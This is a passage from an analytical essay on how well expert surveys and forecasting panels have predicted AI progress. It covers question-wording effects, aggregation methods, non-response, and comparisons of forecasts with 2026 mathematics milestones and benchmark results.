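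Question wording also affects forecasts for more concrete, nearer thresholds. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by that year or earlier.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys both found the effect, in the same direction, but nobody has established its cause. One possibility is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. Respondents who doubt this can answer "never", and some did, but they have to reject the question's premise to do so, which is harder than entering 0% in the fixed-years format. The years listed may also matter, since a question that mentions 40 years makes a wait that long seem ordinary. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal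 weight, which makes the 2047 date a compromise between two groups who disagreed.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is much larger. Some respondents got the HLMI question, which is about tasks. Others got a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

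An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the respondents' combined forecast in 2023 put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024, so it is not limited to one sample. It is much smaller for early arrival. In 2023, the date for a 10% chance was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

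Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two forecasts differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents were very pessimistic. By Adamczewski's calculation, the FAOL forecast reached 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast was already above 50%. If the two events are the same and disruption accounts for the entire difference, respondents must have thought a major disruption at least 60% likely by 2051, even assuming that it would always prevent automation.

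Another possible explanation is the questions that came before. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has thought of "every task" in the abstract. I expect this to matter a good deal, but the 2023 data can't confirm it.

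A survey team could test it by leaving out the occupation questions for some respondents at random.

Respondents may also have misread the questions. Some may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks. The occupations they named as the last to be automated are weak evidence against this, because the largest group was computer and mathematical jobs, followed by the sciences. Others may have considered whether employers would use machines for a job, rather than whether machines could do it. Sarma and colleagues, in a professional review of the field, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were told to ignore. Respondents, who spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole survey, could easily have made the same mistake.

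The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, so random assignment shows only that those differences together affect the answers. The comparison between asking for years and asking for probabilities is easier to interpret because it changes only one thing.

A gap this large makes it hard to call the experts biased from one headline date. If machines reach both thresholds in 2070, the HLMI date will have been 23 years too early and the FAOL date 46 years too late, although both came from the same population in the same month. The direction of the error would depend on which question a critic quoted. If machines reach both thresholds before 2040, all of these 50% dates will have been too late, but that can also happen to a well-calibrated forecaster.

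Writers mostly quote the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

### Combining the answers

Even with the wording settled, someone has to turn hundreds of conflicting forecasts into one. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead. Three invented experts are enough to see the difference:

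| | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Expert B | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Expert C | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean | 34% | 50% | 68% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Both methods give a 50% chance by 2060. The mean gives a one-in-three chance by 2040, almost all of it from A, and only 68% by 2100, because C lowers it. The median follows B, however extreme the other two are. In the real data for both HLMI and FAOL, Adamczewski also found that the median starts below the mean and then overtakes it, which makes it look more confident.

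Averaging the years rather than the probabilities works badly because some people answered "never", which the survey team recorded as 100 million years, and others gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20 years.

Statisticians sometimes recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). This method gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two experts forecast 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the first forecast were 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean would barely change, to 5.05%, while the geometric method would give 1.0%. The method doesn't work well with these data because many forecasts are exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the combined forecast zero.

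Adamczewski also criticised the gamma curves. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points, and in more than 15% of cases the fit was extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. However, replacing the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly hardly changed the aggregate, which depends far more on the choice between mean and median.

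Finally, Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. The table compares the result with the original method. (Adamczewski's version of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
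| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast is not obviously better. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and chose it largely because it gives the same answer whether one combines years or probabilities. Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is also debatable. It stops writers from picking the date they like if the two are one event. But if many FAOL respondents were really forecasting adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and isn't an estimate for either. Adamczewski replies that the original authors had already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree.

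The simplest change, showing how much the experts disagree, may also be the most useful. The middle half of the pooled forecasts for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. Forecasts for FAOL in 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average between the two clusters matches the views of very few experts. The narrow band around the curve in the original paper shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, but readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion.

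### People who did not answer

In 2023, 15% of the researchers with working email addresses replied. In 2024, 10% did (2,052 of 19,874). Portfolio reports that 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. If the researchers who did not reply would have given different dates, the answers to every wording could be biased in the same direction, and randomising which wording each respondent saw would not reveal it.

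Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defended the method in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views little reason to opt in. The team paid respondents $50 and sent repeated reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace also compares the response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but it would predict roughly 10% for an invitation list this long. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

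These are good reasons to think few people dropped out over particular questions. The comparison of response rates is less reassuring, since a normal rate only means the survey is about as exposed to this problem as others. Much of the defence also concerns the questions about human extinction. Grace's best argument there is that people who had barely thought about AI's social impact gave the same median risk as everyone else, but that finding doesn't apply to dates. The nearest equivalent for dates is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample.

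Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts had no significant effect on the dates respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably did little to bias those dates.

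Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, but were only 84% as likely as average to respond. Their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. If half of the invitees had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of the respondents, and correcting for the missing eight percentage points would make an average date about 0.9 years earlier (0.08 × 11).

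Respondents and non-respondents could differ more in ways that nobody can look up. But with a 15% response rate, the forecasts of the 85% who didn't respond would have to differ from those of respondents by 20 years on average to shift the average date by 17 years, the gap between the two question formats.

Some experts are never invited, a separate problem that better reminders can't fix. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as the heads of their companies appear to, leaving them out also makes the published date later.

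### Choosing between wordings

Random assignment makes the groups that see each wording alike on average, so a difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. This holds even when few people reply, because the software randomly assigns a wording to those who do. Such a difference is strong evidence that the dates experts give are sensitive to wording, but it can't show which wording produces more accurate forecasts, since both groups may be wrong, possibly in the same direction.

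An experiment that Grace discusses in the *FAQ*, on estimates of extinction risk, has the same limit. Researchers gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who got the ordinary question. Grace points out that even if others replicate this, it would still be unclear whether the lower answers are more reliable. The examples might have corrected a tendency to overstate small risks, or they might have led people to think the researchers wanted tiny numbers.

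Giving each wording equal weight is a reasonable hedge when it is unclear which one produces more accurate forecasts. Averaging helps if the two wordings lead to errors in opposite directions, but it makes the forecast worse if one wording already produces accurate forecasts and the other doesn't.

Only outcomes can show which format produces more accurate forecasts. The 2023 respondents also forecast 39 narrower tasks, most of which they expected to be feasible within ten years, and the survey team randomised the same two formats for those questions. As the tasks are achieved or missed, researchers can score the formats separately. But a format that does better on tasks a few years away may not do better on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because doubts about whether an event will ever happen probably affect answers much more when the event is remote.

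## Past predictions and survey milestones compared with events

The best-known early predictions of human-level AI were decades too early. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying it after five minutes. Language models did this in a 2024 experiment. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to the modern definition of HLMI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin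 Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

People remember these predictions because they failed, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers believed at the time. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Very few said less than 20 years, and many said 50 years or more. Twenty years was too early, but the group was far more cautious than Simon.

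### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 published predictions about AI in their sample, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of these to a single year. They used the midpoint if the author gave a range, the stated year if the author gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's answer for a group of experts. Some authors had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI. Armstrong and Sotala left those dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common.

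Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of predictions put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest readers but too late to be checked soon. The pattern was the same among experts, non-experts and predictions that had already failed, and they concluded that expert timelines deserved little trust. They found no support for the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just before they die.

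AI Impacts later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public dataset had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the person relied on what experts said. AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation and found that AGI researchers and futurists gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

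AI Impacts also changed how the predictions were coded. Someone who writes "by 2030" may think AI quite likely to arrive by 2020, so recording the prediction as 2030 can make it look later than it was. Where it could, AI Impacts therefore recorded both the latest year by which the forecaster thought AI less likely than not to have arrived and the earliest year by which the forecaster thought it more likely than not.

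The finding about 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all said "twenty years", the first two predictions were wrong, but that is little evidence about the third, which was for 2025. Even if experts and non-experts had really agreed, that would not have shown that either group was inaccurate.

### Scoring the survey milestones

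Forecasts about narrow tasks are easier to check than forecasts about human-level AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers that covered 32 such tasks. Respondents expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Some of these estimates came from only about two dozen people, whereas the 2023 survey collected around 250 estimates for each task.

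The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the 32 tasks with small edits. Grace and colleagues report that between the two surveys, the forecast moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since a year had passed, the average wait shrank by about two years. The 2022 dates would therefore be slightly less accurate than the 2023 dates for tasks that came early, and slightly more accurate for tasks that came late.

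In 2023 the survey defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Nobody can observe that directly. A public demonstration shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps a year or more earlier. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task was infeasible, because labs may not have tried it. Companies have legal reasons, for example, not to release a system that imitates a particular pop star's songs. Using demonstrations to date feasibility therefore puts some events too late, which makes forecasts look earlier relative to events than they were.

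In the table, "achieved" means that by December 2026 some AI system had done the task or clearly could do all of its parts. For tasks outside mathematics, deciding this takes judgement, and the dates achieved are approximate.

| Task | Survey year | 50% date | Status in December 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but not dependably at that speed | Late |
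| Translate most text as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Achieved around 2023 | About on time |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved around 2023 | About 3 years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Not achieved in general; driverless trucks have worked limited routes | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Not achieved | Not yet due |
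| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Achieved by 2026 | At least slightly early |
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | Achieved by 2026 | At least slightly early |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not achieved | Not yet due |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Achieved in 2026 | About 19 years early |
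| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2023 | 2050 | Achieved in 2026 | About 24 years early |

Counting only the six achieved tasks would make researchers' predicted dates look nearly always too late, because it selects for tasks that came early. Three of the ten tasks had 50% dates that fell by the end of 2026, and AI had achieved two of them. Good forecasts would produce about that result, but three tasks are far too few to tell whether these forecasts were good.

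The forecast errors differ more by type of task than by survey. AI reached the translation, essay and software milestones within a few years of the forecast dates. The laundry milestone, the only physical one whose forecast date has passed, came late. The two very large errors are in mathematics.

### Mathematics

Simon and Newell expected an important machine-made theorem by 1968. In 2016, AI researchers expected the theorem milestone to take another 43 years. In 2023, they expected it to take 22 years and problems of Millennium Prize difficulty to take 27. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, had already been solved by 2023.

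The survey's full wording for theorems requires the AI to prove publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, so a single famous proof would not be enough. But OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

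In August, Anthropic also described asking Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but it produced a new, related theorem that nobody had asked for and volunteered to write it up as a paper. Together, these cases meet the milestone about 19 years before its forecast date.

AI solved its first Millennium problem on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company used 10,000 AI agents, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had worked on the same problem for about a year and accused OpenAI of racing to scoop them. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. The dispute over credit has little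 bearing on the forecasts, since both teams' results came decades before 2050.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The announcement was a four-page note, much of which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge describes steering the work towards a promising analogy, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

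Checking such a proof means confirming that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that every step is valid. Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, ran several independent checking programs and certified both the statement and the proof as correct within a day.

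There may be a third case. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics. A group of five specialists led by the physicist David Gross is examining it, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

### What forecasters said about the Millennium problems

Like the 2023 survey, LEAP's 2025 survey produced pessimistic forecasts. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The experts' median forecast was 60% by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters,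 so neither group's background seems to have given it an advantage.

In November 2025 Metaculus had three related questions open, each with few forecasters. The median date for anyone to solve the next Millennium problem was September 2031 (61 forecasters). The median for an AI to solve one independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal, was June 2035 (20 forecasters). The median for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059 (21 forecasters). A larger group of 182 forecasters was more optimistic, giving a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*

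| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI can solve problems of Millennium difficulty | 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP experts | Aug–Sept 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps solve one | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Aug–Sept 2025 | Same | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, 61 people | Nov 2025 | Anyone solves the next one | 50% by Sept 2031 |
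| Metaculus, 20 people | Nov 2025 | AI alone solves one, in a peer-reviewed journal | 50% by June 2035 |
| Metaculus, 21 people | Nov 2025 | Anyone solves the Riemann hypothesis | 50% by Dec 2059 |
| Metaculus, 182 people | Before the question closed | Anyone solves another before 2028 | 58% |

Forecasts remained too late even as results accumulated. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, a week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters expected a proof in 2035. If so, their forecast had moved up 24 years from 2059 but was still nine years too late.

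Specialists were surprised too. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, said "I really did not see this coming at all" in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to live to see a proof of even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. These remarks show that the result was unexpected, but they cannot be scored as forecasts. Reporters also had little reason to quote mathematicians who were not surprised.

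An expert can know why current methods will fail without knowing how soon a person or an AI will find another. In August, the Fields medallist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from the approaches Claude had then tried to the actual Riemann hypothesis. He may well have been right. At first glance, Keating thought the November proof used completely different ideas from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, and Alpöge traces the November proof to an argument for an analogous problem.

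The reasons LEAP's panellists gave are more useful, because they wrote them down in advance. Those with high forecasts most often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who claimed in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". They also mentioned AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of those with low forecasts did not mention Hassabis's claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

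Hassabis's deadline passed in mid-2026, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September. His prediction was slightly early and named the wrong company, but it was much closer than any panel's median forecast. Discounting statements from people who are selling something removed the best information available in this case, though it is normally sensible. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, has since called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

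### The fine print

The LEAP question has not resolved. Under its rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says it is, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement. For the question to resolve, five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI."

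Mayland gave 2% for 2027, because the two-year rule required publication by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", so his 2% will get a Brier score of 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. Someone who had foreseen the 2026 proofs but overlooked the two-year rule and said 80% would score 0.64. These scores will correctly measure accuracy on the question as written, but they will be a misleading measure of who understood AI.

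The rule also makes the 2030 forecasts look less bad. To count by the end of 2030, a solution must appear in print by the end of 2028, and the institute must then act promptly. Some panellists who said 20% may have expected AI to solve a problem by 2030 but doubted that the solution would count by then. Mayland himself suggests that the rule may have lowered the forecasts. It can't explain much of the caution about 2040, because the same delay is a small part of that longer period.

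If the institute accepts one of the solutions by 2030, the median expert's forecast of 20.4% will score 0.63 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. Acceptance is not assured. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize, and Bridson points out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

### How much one large miss can show

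A miss of 24 years is weaker evidence that experts predict events too late than its size suggests. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p and it happens, the outcome favors a rival who was certain of it by a factor of 1/p. Even if the question resolves "yes" by 2030, the evidence against the LEAP experts' 20.4% would be at most about 5 to 1, and against the superforecasters' 10% it would be at most 10 to 1.

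The 2023 survey's miss is harder to weigh in this way, because its strength as evidence depends on how much probability respondents put on the first three years. That can't be worked out from the survey's 50% date of 2050, which was 27 years away.

The misses on the theorem milestone, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are not independent, because a rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability probably explains all three. Using different panels adds little independence, because they could all read the same news.

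The episode shows that several kinds of forecasters, in several years, predicted mathematical milestones too late. The 2023 respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to wire a house in 2040, prove publishable theorems in 2045 and solve a Millennium problem in 2050. AI has now done both kinds of mathematics but can't wire a house.

Mayland had suspected that Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines and vice versa, might lead him to overestimate how difficult the problems were for AI. *Understanding AI* raises the related possibility that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A computer can check a proof line by line, which gives developers a clear signal for improving their models, but there is no equally convenient way to check the wiring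 behind a wall.

Moving every date by the same amount can't correct an error in the order of milestones. Taking twenty years off the 2023 forecasts would have made the date for publishable theorems nearly right, but it would also have moved the date for robots wiring new homes to 2020, which was too early.

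## Forecasts of benchmark scores compared with results

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of when AI will be able to do a surgeon's work, because deciding whether AI has reached that milestone takes judgement and two careful reviewers could date it differently. With a benchmark, forecasters predict the score on a given date, and the published result shows whether they were too low or too high. Several groups have made such forecasts since 2021. Some were too low and others too high.

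### Two tests, 2021 to 2023

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on two difficult tests. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and the best model solved about 7% of them when the test came out in January 2021. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The best model, GPT-3, had scored 44% on it, where guessing gives about 25%. The AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares the forecasts with the results:

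| Test | Starting score | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters expected a gain of 13 points on MMLU, and the actual gain was 24. On MATH they expected 6 points and the gain was 43, about seven times as much. They had also thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, so their ranges were much too narrow as well as too low. They had some reason to expect slow progress on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if that trend continued.

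Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and had the impression that most colleagues expected less still. Steinhardt's forecasts a year later, for scores in mid-2023, were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the new forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so the forecast was slightly high for MATH and slightly low for MMLU.

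Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin, consisting of two forecasts by one person, who had just seen the first year's results, and the AI experts' answers in a tournament held later in 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

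The Forecasting Research Institute held that tournament, known as the XPT, from June to October 2022. It wanted to learn whether people who disagreed about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions is correlated with particular views about long-term risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a rounder figure of 170, half of each.) The experts came from several fields, and only some specialized in AI.

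Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the groups, and participants could debate and revise their forecasts again. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. One of these concerned QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. The last asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

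| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The natural reading is that these figures are the chance each group gave to at least this much progress. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions and average about 50%. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and superforecasters were much further below it.

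The Olympiad question should probably not count towards the average. Forecasters had to predict a year, and reviewers could score the question by 2025 only because the event came early, which is the censoring problem again. The three test-score questions don't have this problem because their dates were fixed. Without the Olympiad question, the averages are 30.0% for experts and 12.2% for superforecasters.

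How surprising would those averages be for a group with no bias? If the three questions were independent, the chance of an average this low or lower would be

s³ ÷ 6

where s is the sum of the three probabilities. (The formula holds as long as s is no more than 1.) For experts, s is 0.899 and the chance is 12%. For superforecasters, s is 0.366 and the chance is 0.8%. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' record quite easily, but not the superforecasters'. The questions weren't independent, though, since better language models raised all three scores. Luck is therefore a likelier explanation for both groups than these percentages suggest.

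Both groups may have predicted too little progress partly because they underestimated spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence forecast that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

The same people made the opposite error about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, and expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

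| In 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

These misses are hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters generally expect too little change. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which put them closer to the results on AI but further from them on climate technology. AI experts may have done better on AI because they knew something useful about it, but the same pattern would appear if specialists generally expect more of their own technology.

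Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Despite its good overall results, the no-change rule did poorly on AI tests. A record score can't fall, so no change is the lowest sensible forecast, and the participants' forecasts were already too low.

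The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. The evidence that medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was none that they beat the trend. Medians could not have corrected the forecasts for AI, because most people made the same error.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help settle whom to believe about long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that accuracy and risk beliefs are unrelated, because the accuracy score was a noisy measure of skill. It was based on 38 questions, many of them about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

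More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

Members of LEAP, the institute's current panel, could learn from the XPT's results. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

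A reader who commented on the institute's post pointed out that the number was based on very few problems. The section that GPT-5.2 took had 15. When the panel made its forecasts, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. In effect, the median expert predicted that the best model's total would rise from one problem to two, and it rose to five.

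A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the jump is weaker evidence about the models' underlying ability than it looks. The panel, however, was forecasting the record score, which can rise by chance. The site keeps replacing its problems, many models attempt each new set, and any of them may score high by luck. Under the question's rules, a later low score doesn't cancel an earlier high one. A forecaster who considered this would have raised the estimate somewhat even without expecting AI's ability to improve. The median expert seems to have underestimated the test's noise, the models' ability, or both.

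LEAP's spring 2026 survey used a less jumpy measure, METR's time horizon at 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, as described earlier. The superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. When METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, that was already above the public's forecast. It was 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 below the superforecasters', with more than seven months to go. Since the record had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, 84% of the gain that the median expert expected by December had arrived in under three weeks. (The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few panellists could have seen the figure before they answered.)

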